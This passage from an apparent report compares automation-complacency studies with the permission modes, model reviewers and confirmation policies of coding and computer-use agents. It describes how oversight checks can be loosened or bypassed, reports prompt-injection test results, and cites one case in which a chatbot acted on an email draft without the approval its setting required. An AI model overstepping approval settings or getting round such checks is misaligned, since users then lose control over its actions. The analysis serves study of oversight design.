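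All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation resumed after the ten manual minutes, both groups that had taken the task back detected significantly more failures than before. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the improvement would have lasted or how often people would need another period of manual control.

This supports the refined form of prediction 3, but the system gave the task back to the participants without their choosing it, which makes this adaptive automation. In the process-control series, operators who set their own level seldom changed it, so there is little reason to expect operators to schedule periods of manual work for themselves. The people who most need ten minutes of manual work may be the least aware of it, because part of complacency is not noticing the failures that would show them they need it.

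In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated between manual and automated control of a task every ten minutes. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, and there was no lasting drop in performance when people resumed manual control. So a system could occasionally return a task to the operator without much disruption, though Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automating a task for long periods might have a different effect.

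Results differ on whether people monitor reliable automation less closely. In the 1992 experiment, participants using a system of constant reliability missed failures at much the same rate whether it caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the malfunctions. Bailey's students caught 91 per cent of the failures when the automation was less reliable and only 80 per cent when it was more reliable, and the process-control series also found complacency with a reliable system. One possible reason for the difference is that the 1992 experiment had only about six people at each constant level. Together, the results suggest that reliable automation tends to make people less watchful, but they don't show exactly how reliable it has to be.

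### From a few hours to several months

Most of these participants were students or other people with no experience of the system, and they used it for between one and eight hours. Such experiments are good at isolating causes. For example, the yoked groups had the same automation but did not choose its level, so comparing them with the groups that did shows that choosing the level added work. Short experiments can also show that an effect appears quickly. If monitoring gets worse within 20 minutes, professionals don't need months of use to be at risk, although experience may teach some of them to watch more carefully.

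Short experiments can't show how a setting changes over a year. Nobody in these simulations built up a list of saved rules, got used to a tool over hundreds of sessions, or lost skills through lack of practice. In the 1992 experiment on alternating control, the benefit of automating a task generally shrank within a couple of hours as participants practised. Practice could also make choosing easier, so the extra workload that Bailey measured after 20 minutes of training might be smaller for an expert. These effects could work in opposite directions, and the simulations can't show their net effect.

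The experiments also leave out operators' knowledge of the stakes, which was a main reason for letting them choose. Participants in a simulation know only what appears on the screen. The results may therefore understate the value of choice for professionals. They may also miss cases where operators know the stakes but still don't change the setting.

Prediction 5, on confusion about the mode, remains largely untested in these experiments, which mainly measured performance, workload, trust and the detection of failures. Participants chose among a handful of levels themselves, so none of them worked under a rule that a colleague had saved a year earlier.

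Failures in the laboratory were also much more frequent and less harmful than they would be in most real work. In the 1992 experiment, the most reliable automation missed one malfunction in eight, and an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would limit performance even if automation caught 99 per cent or more of malfunctions. Students lost only a point on a score when they missed a fault, but a developer who approves the wrong command may lose files. Fear of that may make developers more careful than the students were, but if harmful commands are rare, developers will also have fewer reminders to check.

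## Product documentation: how the modes work in coding agents

Claude Code went from version 2.1.246 on 26 August 2026 to version 2.1.322 on 12 November, judging by the versions Soldani (2026) checked *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against. That is about one version number a day. Several of these versions changed what a permission mode allows or which mode a session starts in, so a developer can lose track of what a mode means without ever switching modes. In the laboratory studies, by contrast, the levels participants chose among stayed the same throughout.

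### From one switch to separate controls

By the end of 2024 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had an on/off setting that let the agent run commands without asking. Users called it "YOLO mode", and Cursor later renamed it Auto-Run.

OpenAI's Codex began in 2025 with three approval modes. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) describes them as a single dial running from "suggest" through "auto-edit" to "full-auto". According to PromptLayer's *Codex approval mode*, Codex could read files and propose changes under "suggest" but waited for approval before acting. Under "auto-edit" it wrote files without asking but needed approval to run commands. Under "full-auto" it also ran commands without asking, inside a sandbox with controlled network access.

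OpenAI later split Codex's single mode setting into two, one for when Codex must ask for approval and one for what it can access. The old and new names are easy to confuse, but "full-auto" kept the sandbox, whereas today's "full access" removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic added a model reviewer. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in late April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and Full Access. They argue that frustration pushed people into Full Access, or into writing rules so broad that the prompts lost much of their meaning. Claude Code users had a similar choice. Its default asked before every file write and shell command, and some developers who wanted to leave a long task running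 skipped the permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the first announcement of its reviewer, presented the new mode as a middle path between the two.

In one of the process-control experiments, most operators settled on a level of automation that left the decisions to them, whereas in auto mode a model reviewer makes the decisions. Auto mode is therefore in the middle of the scale for risk, if the reviewer works, but near the top for how little the user decides.

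### Claude Code's six modes

The four modes compared earlier on one small job correspond to Anthropic's Manual, accept edits, plan and bypass modes. Anthropic also has auto and "don't ask" modes.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions | How to enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, read-only commands | Claude Code asks | Shift+Tab |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file changes inside the project | Claude Code asks | Shift+Tab |
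| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Shift+Tab or `/plan` |
| Auto | Reads, edits inside the project, and whatever the reviewer passes | The reviewer blocks them | The usual starting mode, or Shift+Tab |
| Don't ask | What Manual runs without asking, plus anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code refuses | At startup only |
| Bypass | Almost everything | A few get a prompt or a refusal | Shift+Tab, if the user enabled it at startup |

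Some of the mode names are misleading. "Accept edits" also covers several file commands inside the project folder, including `rm`, which deletes files. "Don't ask" blocks any action that would normally need a prompt, which suits unattended automated jobs. In an ordinary permission prompt, however, "don't ask again" allows the action to run from now on.

Besides changing permissions, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic. A user who switches to it to avoid permission prompts will probably also get fewer questions about the task, and some of the questions the agent skips might have prevented overreach.

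In the terminal, Shift+Tab cycles through the modes in a fixed order: Manual, accept edits, plan, then bypass and auto if they are available, and back to Manual. When bypass is available, it comes directly after plan, in which the agent isn't supposed to change the project at all. A user switching from plan to auto then passes through bypass.

The status bar shows the active mode's name beside a symbol, which is a pause sign for Manual and plan and a double arrow for the other four modes. "Don't ask" therefore has the same symbol as bypass, although it may allow no more than Manual does.

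In a terminal session started with bypass available, Claude Code doesn't enforce the limits of plan mode. The model still has instructions to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file or run a command, the action goes ahead without a prompt. Two developers can therefore both see "plan mode on" when the limits are enforced for only one of them. Sarter and Woods described similar confusion in cockpits.

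### What a change of mode leaves in place

Deny rules block matching actions in all six modes, including bypass. Rules that force a prompt still do so in auto mode, but in "don't ask" mode they block the action instead. A developer who wants to check only the push, as in the earlier example, can work in auto mode and add one rule that forces a prompt for `git push`. By default, auto mode lets the agent push content that passes the reviewer to any branch of the current repository, except one whose name marks it as a deployment target. The `git push` rule matches the text of the command, so it won't force a prompt for a push inside a script.

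Claude Code also restricts deletions of what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the root of the disk, the home folder or the project folder itself. Allow rules cannot approve a deletion that Claude Code recognises as targeting one of these paths. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such deletions immediately. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, although other commands can delete the same folders.

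From version 2.1.311, released by mid-November 2026, a user can turn off even this prompt in bypass mode by starting Claude Code with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic recommends this only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

Other safeguards vary with the mode. Claude Code protects certain files, including its own settings and the folder where Git stores a project's history. Allow rules saved in settings can't approve writes to these files in advance. Auto mode sends such writes to the reviewer, while bypass mode performs them immediately.

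The effect of allow rules depends on the mode. In bypass mode they have no effect, because the actions they would permit run anyway. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code without the reviewer seeing it, such as a rule for every shell command or for everything that starts with `python`. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. Claude Code restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode, and the settings files don't change in the meantime.

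As a result, Manual mode can be looser than auto mode for some commands, even though it looks stricter. Suppose a developer saved a rule allowing `python *` months ago and now works in auto mode. When the agent wants to run `python cleanup.py`, the reviewer checks the command first. The developer becomes uneasy about the task and presses Shift+Tab to switch to Manual, intending to watch more closely. The old rule applies again, so the next `python cleanup.py` runs with no prompt and no reviewer. The status bar shows only that Manual mode is on.

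Anthropic could avoid this by dropping the broad rules in Manual mode too, but that would override rules that users wrote deliberately. It could instead show users a list of the rules that apply again when they leave auto mode, which would have a smaller downside.

### Codex's separate controls

Codex has no direct equivalent of Claude Code's list of six. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate settings that users can combine.

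The sandbox mode determines what commands can access. Under `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Under `workspace-write`, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, with network access off by default. `danger-full-access` removes these limits.

Codex's approval policy determines when it asks the user for permission. Under `on-request`, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside. Under `never`, it does what it can within the sandbox without asking. Documentation from May 2026 also lists `untrusted`, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. A later guide from Inventive HQ reports that OpenAI has retired this policy and that an old configuration file that uses it can stop Codex from starting. A fourth option, the granular policy, still prompts the user for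 some categories of request and automatically rejects requests in the others.

Another setting controls whether the user or a reviewing model handles Codex's approval requests. Sending requests to the model doesn't expand the sandbox.

Codex's three sandbox modes, three approval policies (`untrusted`, `on-request` and `never`) and two reviewers make 15 distinct combinations, because the choice of reviewer has no effect when Codex never asks for approval. Without `untrusted`, nine remain. A user can set authority and resources independently, as in Miller's account of delegation, and so can give Codex full authority within a restricted sandbox.

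Few people will want to reason about nine combinations, and OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page from September 2026, lists only three choices: ask for approval, approve for me, and full access. The first two use the same sandbox and differ only in the reviewer. OpenAI has thus returned to a single setting with three options, though the separate controls are still available. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes named profiles, which users can write to limit edits to selected folders, for instance. These profiles resemble plays in Miller's Playbook.

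Codex recommends starting with `workspace-write` and `on-request` approvals in folders under version control, where developers can usually undo a bad edit, and with `read-only` elsewhere. Even in a writable folder, Codex keeps Git's own records read-only, so a commit, which writes to them, should need approval to run outside the sandbox.

For exceptions, OpenAI recommends rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands based on their first words, instead of widening the sandbox. These rules can be narrow. One that OpenAI (2026) published in an account of how its staff use Codex allows commands that view or list pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but not commands that merge them. Staff can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. They can't select full access, because a company-wide requirement permits only the other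 two sandbox modes.

### Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI

The other coding agents combine the same elements differently. The table follows *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a review whose product descriptions date from April 2026. The GitHub Copilot column covers both the agent mode in the code editor and Copilot CLI, its terminal version. Gemini CLI is Google's terminal agent.

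| | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Edits files by itself, asks before shell commands | Agent mode: runs freely inside a sandbox, asks at its boundary. Copilot CLI: the user must first trust each folder | Restricted mode, which asks about every action |
| How the user loosens it | Auto-Run, which skips approvals | Copilot CLI: permissions for the whole session, or a YOLO mode | A dialog that expands permissions when the agent needs more |
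| Standing rules | Plain-language files that the model should follow, and administrators' policies that the system enforces | Copilot CLI: startup options that allow or deny particular tools for one session | A configuration file, with rules as fine as a single parameter of a tool |
| What the user sees when deciding | A summary with detail on demand | Agent mode: a summary with detail on demand | The request with an explanation of its risk |
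| Whether permissions shrink again | Yes, through the administrators' policy | Copilot CLI: session permissions accumulate | The dialog only expands them |

The products differ most in how long a permission lasts. Copilot CLI options and Codex's session approvals end with the session. A rule in Gemini CLI's configuration file stays until somebody edits it, and Claude Code's saved shell rules also persist. Permissions that expire mean more prompts for the user, but they limit how far drift can go before the permissions reset.

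None of the 21 products in the review showed users how far their permissions had grown during a session. The active mode is usually easy to find, but its label doesn't show the underlying rules. For example, Cortex Code, Snowflake's coding agent, has a picker beside the chat box that offers Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* explains that a switch applies to the current chat.

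### Which way the switches point

The basic controls make tightening permissions at least as easy as loosening them. Snowflake's picker and Codex's menu make both equally easy. In Claude Code's terminal, switching from auto to Manual takes one press of Shift+Tab, while switching back takes at least three.

The products differ in the choices they offer when they interrupt the user. When Claude Code asks about a shell command in Manual or accept-edits mode, and auto mode is available, the prompt includes the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves the command and changes the mode for the rest of the session, so a user who only wanted to get past one prompt can hand over hundreds of later decisions with the same keystroke. Anthropic added the option in version 2.1.247, after the late-August release that Soldani checked. Claude Code omits the option when one of the user's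 own rules forced the prompt, since auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

The question at the end of planning also lets the user change the mode. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or keep planning. If auto mode isn't available, the first option is to continue with automatic edits. If the user started the session with bypass enabled, it becomes "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session". With one answer, the user both judges the plan and decides how closely the agent will be watched while carrying it out.

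Shift+Tab makes mode errors more likely because its effect changes when the approval question is open. Normally the key takes the user out of plan mode, but while the question is open, it approves the plan. To leave without approving, the user has to press Esc first.

The first time a user starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code displays a warning and asks them to accept responsibility. If they accept, it records the answer and skips the warning in later sessions.

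Limits that users state in chat are less durable. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer in auto mode treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it by rereading the conversation at each check. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code compacts it, replacing older messages with a shorter version, and the user's message may be lost. If that happens, a push that the default rules allow will go through. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

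A saved permission can outlast a prohibition, which is the reverse of what a careful supervisor would want. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command saves a permission that lasts for months, while the instruction "don't push" may be lost within hours. The permission is also easier to set because the option is already on the screen, whereas a lasting prohibition requires the user to know about deny rules and write one.

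Anthropic makes approvals in chat narrow. If the reviewer has blocked a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user can't clear the block just by writing "you can force-push". The user also has to name the branch, and the approval covers one push unless the user makes it a standing one.

Few prompts offer to tighten permissions. The clearest example appears in auto mode, the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder. Claude Code then lets the user answer yes or no, either once or permanently, so tightening permissions is as easy as loosening them. A permanent no adds a block to the user's settings that applies in every later session and every mode. Undoing the block takes more work, because the user must remove the setting from every file that contains it and restart any running sessions.

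Repeated blocks seem like a natural point to suggest closer supervision. Claude Code does go back to asking the user after repeated blocks, but auto mode resumes once they approve the action in question. When a single action is blocked, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the action on a screen where they can approve it so that the agent may try again. As Anthropic describes it, the screen does not suggest switching to Manual.

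OpenAI makes it harder to switch to a more permissive mode for the first time. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which includes Codex, users must turn on "approve for me" and "full access" in the settings before either appears in the menu. Turning one on doesn't select it or change existing chats. Once a mode is in the menu, switching to it is as easy as switching away from it, so the extra step protects new users more than experienced ones.

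One defense of offering only looser modes is that a permission prompt is direct evidence that the user is being interrupted, while no comparable event shows that a mode is too loose. If the looser mode is also safer, as Anthropic claims for auto mode, the offer may even help users. The argument is weaker for the plan prompt's bypass option, since Anthropic recommends that mode only in isolated environments. It also overlooks events that would justify suggesting a stricter mode, such as a first push to a shared repository.

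*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls the general pattern "expand-only" and found it dominant among the products it examined. The only two exceptions it counts are OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and Cursor's administrator policy, which lets the administrator, not the developer, narrow permissions. This count is a little strict, because the paper acknowledges that users can also narrow permissions by editing Claude Code's settings. It adds that they rarely do so, which is plausible, but it gives no usage data. It proposes that products let users revoke permissions during a session and notify them when their accumulated "always allow" answers have materially widened what the agent may do.

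### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic first released auto mode earlier in 2026 as an opt-in research preview. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider kept Manual as the default for the time being so that administrators could review the change.

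The exception ended with version 2.1.283, which came out between late August and mid-November. It made auto the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, on every plan and provider. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, extending the change from developers to users who may never have seen a shell command.

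By late November, Claude Code still started in Manual in a few cases, including for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data and in runs without an interactive user. In those runs, it refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it, because there is nobody to ask.

Anthropic justified the change mainly with tests in which the reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. The reviewer uses extra computation for each action it checks, but on 7 August Anthropic stopped charging for this computation for Claude Code users on the plans it was switching. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers rely on.

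Claude Code shows a notice with a link at the top of the terminal only the first time the new default puts a session in auto mode. People who had already chosen another default in their personal settings keep it, though on the affected plans Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch. Administrators can set a different default for the whole organisation.

A new default mode can matter more than the keystrokes for switching modes. If developers switch as rarely as the process-control operators did, many will stay in the default. Those operators knew they had several levels to choose from, but someone who first installs Claude Code in November 2026 may never learn what Manual mode is like.

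A project's settings file normally outranks the user's personal one. Claude Code ignores a starting mode of "auto" in a project's file, so that a downloaded project can't loosen permissions by itself. But it then uses the built-in default instead of the user's personal choice. Since the built-in default is now auto, a developer who has set Manual as a personal default should still end up in auto when opening a project whose file asks for it. The safeguard worked as intended when the built-in default was Manual. Choosing a mode explicitly at launch avoids the problem, as does a rule from the organisation's administrators.

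### How typical these designs are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review, classified the security mechanisms of 21 products for coding, computer use and business tasks. Sixteen let users configure what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let someone write rules. Claude Code and Codex do all three, so their basic design is common.

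Most of the products that ask for approval do so one command or call at a time, and the most common choices are yes, no, and an option to apply the answer to later requests. Users get the least explanation in the prompt they see most often, which shows the raw command on a single line. Rarer kinds of approval come with more information, such as a comparison of the old and new versions of a file or a summary of the plan.

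The review also found that no product automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's request, although five academic papers had proposed ways to do it. It took this as evidence that human approval is indispensable, since 21 independent makers had converged on it. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic's reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, and within months of the review's cut-off it was the default in one of the most prominent of the 21 products. The makers may have converged on human approval because model reviewers weren't yet good enough. The review's other arguments, in particular that a request can leave out something only the user knows, don't depend on what makers shipped.

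Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT's browsing agent, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, and Codex. They found that the products tended toward either frequent prompts or an automatic review that users could barely see or control. Codex did better than the others because its automatic review was a visible setting, off by default, that users could disable at any time. However, users had to apply it to every tool in a session or to none.

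The Claude chatbot produced a more troubling result. With a tool set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and a technical log marked the action as not requiring approval. The other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it from an existing session, which kept the access whenever the user reopened it. Only one of the five products is mainly a coding agent, and these products change fast, so the findings may not carry over to Claude Code or to later versions. They do show that a product's behaviour may not match a label such as "Needs approval".

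Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner also examined, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Most commercial products let users revise permissions later, so they are ahead by this standard. The other review rates the same kind of product poorly because its criterion is whether permissions ever shrink in ordinary use. Both judgments can be right, since users can delete Claude Code's saved rules, but its prompts offer ways to add rules and almost never a way to remove one.

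## Product documentation: confirmation and takeover in computer-use agents

An allow rule cannot match a click on a screen because the click has no text, and only the screen image shows whether it opens the next page of results or places an order. Asking the user to approve every click would make a short task very slow. Otherwise, something has to identify which clicks need approval, and in several of these products the model that does the clicking also identifies them.

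### What OpenAI's agents ask about

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, as a research preview in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. It trained the model to ask the user before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email, and to refuse some tasks outright, including trading stocks. Operator asks in the chat. In one example, it has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks the user whether to send it.

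OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode for entering passwords and card numbers, in which the user controls the browser and the agent takes no screenshots. That step is fully manual, and the agent then resumes.

OpenAI added watch mode for email and similar sites. It paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The laboratory studies offer some support for this design, since people monitored automation best when they had nothing else to do. Watch mode discourages other work, but it can't detect whether a user who occasionally moves the mouse is paying attention.

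OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025 and has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page refers users to ChatGPT Work, which has a cloud browser (one that runs on a remote computer). OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* treats permission to visit a website separately from consent to a particular step. By default, the agent asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Whatever the setting, ChatGPT is supposed to ask again before a step that is hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as a payment or a booking. In July 2026, OpenAI still limited the cloud browser to public sites that required no sign-in or payment.

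A secure form has replaced takeover for most sign-ins. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the password goes straight to the remote browser without being shown to the agent's model. The user then stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so a sign-in works rather like a saved allow rule.

Unlike in watch mode, a task in the cloud browser continues after the user closes the computer, and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

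### Plans, websites and applications

As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes for the company's browser extension. In Manual mode, formerly "Ask before acting", Claude asks the user before acting. In Auto mode, Claude checks each action for safety, and any that look unsafe are blocked. In Skip mode, formerly "Act without asking", Claude acts without asking or checking.

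In Manual, the version of the side panel determines what the user approves. In the classic panel, Claude first writes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it, but asks before visiting other sites or taking sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, Claude asks before each action instead of writing a plan for approval. The user can allow that action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.

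In every mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages, and requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information. The permission requirement seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of Skip as a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, unless that description covers only routine actions.

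On the desktop, users usually approve an agent's access one application at a time. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex asks before it uses each application, and the user can answer "Always allow". Allowing a music player risks little, while allowing a browser gives Codex access to pages where the user is already signed in. Codex may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. OpenAI blocks it from operating terminal programs or Codex itself, because it could otherwise get around its own security rules. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that users can later remove an application from the always-allowed list. Administrators can also stop members from saving these approvals, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*.

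Google supplies its computer-use model to developers as a component. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* states that the model only proposes the next action, so how often the user sees a prompt depends partly on the developer's application.

### Buying one pair of shoes

OpenAI's example of a risky action is buying the wrong shoes. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a pair of running shoes at two shops and buy them from the second. At the first shop, the agent opens the site, searches, and opens the page for the shoes. At the second, it does the same, then picks a size, adds the shoes to the basket and goes to the checkout. That is nine actions, not counting signing in and placing the order. The second shop already has the user's address and card. The user has saved no permissions, and is signed in to the shop in their own Chrome browser but not in OpenAI's remote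 browsers.

| Product and setting | What one approval covers | Prompts | What the user does by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | One consequential action | 1 | Signs in |
| Cloud browser, asking about every site | One website, or one consequential action | 3 | Signs in |
| Cloud browser, reviewing addresses automatically | One consequential action | 1 | Signs in |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual, classic panel | The plan | 1 | Places the order |
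| Claude in Chrome, Manual, newer panel, allowing once | One action | 9 | Places the order |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual, newer panel, allowing each site | Everything routine on one website | 2 | Places the order |
| Claude in Chrome, Auto | Nothing, unless the check blocks an action | 0 | Places the order |
| Claude in Chrome, Skip | Nothing | 0 | Places the order |

These counts follow from the documentation, and real sessions may differ. Cautious users of Claude in Chrome see one prompt in the classic panel and nine in the newer one, although the mode is called Manual in both. They can reduce the nine to two by allowing whole sites, or to none by choosing Auto, the newer panel's default. The newer panel makes Manual much more laborious for people who want to approve each step.

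The prompts also differ in what they protect. Allowing the first shop's site matters little, because the agent only reads pages there. Only the confirmation before the order lets the user avoid buying the wrong shoes, and OpenAI keeps it no matter how many sites the user has allowed. If the user reorders next month with both sites allowed and the sign-in still valid, the agent should stop only for that confirmation.

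### How often the agent recognises that it should ask

The single prompt in Operator's row appears only if the model recognises that it is about to do something consequential. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and on average the model asked for confirmation 92 per cent of the time when it was needed. If real use resembled the test, an agent that reached one step a day that needed confirmation would go ahead without asking about once every twelve days.

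When OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025, it reran the test and reported 94 per cent overall and 100 per cent for financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0 per cent overall for ChatGPT agent, but 100 per cent for financial transactions and for editing permissions, and 99.9 per cent for high-stakes communications, so most of the misses must have involved less serious actions. OpenAI adds that the overall figure is too low because many of the failures it counted were not real ones. The same table lists the two Operator models at 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, lower than OpenAI first reported, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

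These figures measure only whether an agent asks when it should, so one that asked before every click would score 100 per cent. None of the three results comes with a rate of unnecessary questions. OpenAI does treat needless requests for confirmation as a fault in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes them in a check for deceptive behaviour.

A confirmation also works only if the user notices the mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and found 13 errors. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. If the agent asks for confirmation in 92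 per cent of the cases where it should, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes it asks about to achieve that reduction. Bailey's students, who had several tasks at once, caught between 77 and 89 per cent of faults. Checking one specific step should be easier than watching gauges, but users still have to read details such as the date on the reminder.

Another weakness is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack targets the same model that decides whether to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such scenarios, all of which had fooled earlier versions, and the final model was susceptible in 23 per cent of them. OpenAI judged only one of these remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor, which can pause the agent when it detects something suspicious, caught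 it.

### Automatic review for people who don't write code

Under a change Anthropic announced in October 2026, an automated check replaces most permission prompts by default in most Claude apps, not only for developers. In the browser, the check can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. It can therefore take a button's label into account, which makes it better suited to screen work than a text-matching rule.

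Anthropic writes that the data in its announcement are specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. One test involved a browser, but it used a substitute integration instead of the Chrome extension. The published evidence is therefore weakest for the people the October change affects most, who may use Claude for email, bookings and spreadsheets.

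Their risks differ from a programmer's. Anthropic's browser guide gives data theft and prompt injection as examples of what the check looks for. A reminder set for Tuesday instead of Thursday would look harmless. In Claude Code, the reviewer also compares actions with the user's request. A similar comparison might catch the wrong day if the user had stated the right one, but it couldn't if the user had assumed Claude would know.

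Taking the decision away from the user may also be less necessary in this kind of work. Someone who can't interpret a shell command can easily answer a question such as "Send this to Anna Berg?" OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes such a prompt, in which ChatGPT explains what personal information it will share, where it will go and why. But even easy questions can come too often, and an automatic check is clearly better than Skip, which has none.

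Anthropic advises users to monitor the agent closely, or consider returning to Manual, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Returning to Manual requires users to switch at the right moment, which the operators in the laboratory seldom did. The newer Chrome panel remembers the chosen mode for future sessions, which is useful after a switch to Manual but risky after a switch to Skip.

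### Who decides which steps need consent

Participants in the process-control experiments chose the level of automation themselves. In computer-use agents, the user, the maker and the model each set part of it. The user chooses which sites or applications the agent may use, which is adaptable automation. The maker's ban on purchases in Claude in Chrome is static because no setting lifts it. When the model decides that a step is serious enough to return to the user, the system changes the level in response to an event, so confirmation is adaptive automation.

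Makers have good reasons to keep some of these decisions. They can study mistakes across many users, and *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* found that people who set their own level of automation sometimes do worse than people with a preset one. A fixed list of steps that always need consent also limits how far permissions can drift. Even if a user allows every website, the agent can still ask before a payment.

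An agent's maker can't know what an action means to a particular user. A repeat order of printer paper may need no confirmation, while accepting a meeting invitation may matter a great deal. OpenAI has made its confirmation policy more flexible for developers than for users. It used to train a single policy into the model. Since GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it has supplied the policy as written instructions, with its own rules for high-risk actions and others that developers can change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI said the design would also let users set stricter rules in some areas, but that it was not launching this yet.

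Written instructions are easier to update than trained behaviour, but, unlike permission rules, they only guide the model. The same is true of a user's instruction to "check with me before you accept any invitation". The model will probably comply, but if it doesn't, there may be nothing outside the model to pause the click.

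## Usage records: what people approve and which modes they choose

The makers of coding agents can record how users answer prompts and which modes they work in, over far longer periods than any laboratory study. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. They were collected when sessions started in Manual by default, so users had to choose to let the agent run unsupervised. Now that auto mode is the default, a count of sessions without prompts would be much weaker evidence of what people want.

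### Prompts and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. It gives no sample or period for either figure, so part of the difference may come from how it counted. If the increase is real, it's a little surprising, because saved rules remove the most routine prompts and should leave a larger proportion of doubtful ones. The agent may also have improved and proposed fewer actions that users object to.

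Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people do refuse things when they stop to think about them.

The 39 and 3 per cent rates are not directly comparable, because a plan contains many decisions and a prompt usually contains one. Suppose a user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to any single step and rejects a plan if any step in it is objectionable. That user would reject a plan with 16 independent steps about 39 per cent of the time. Real plans and objections are messier, so the calculation only shows that both rates could come from the same user paying the same attention.

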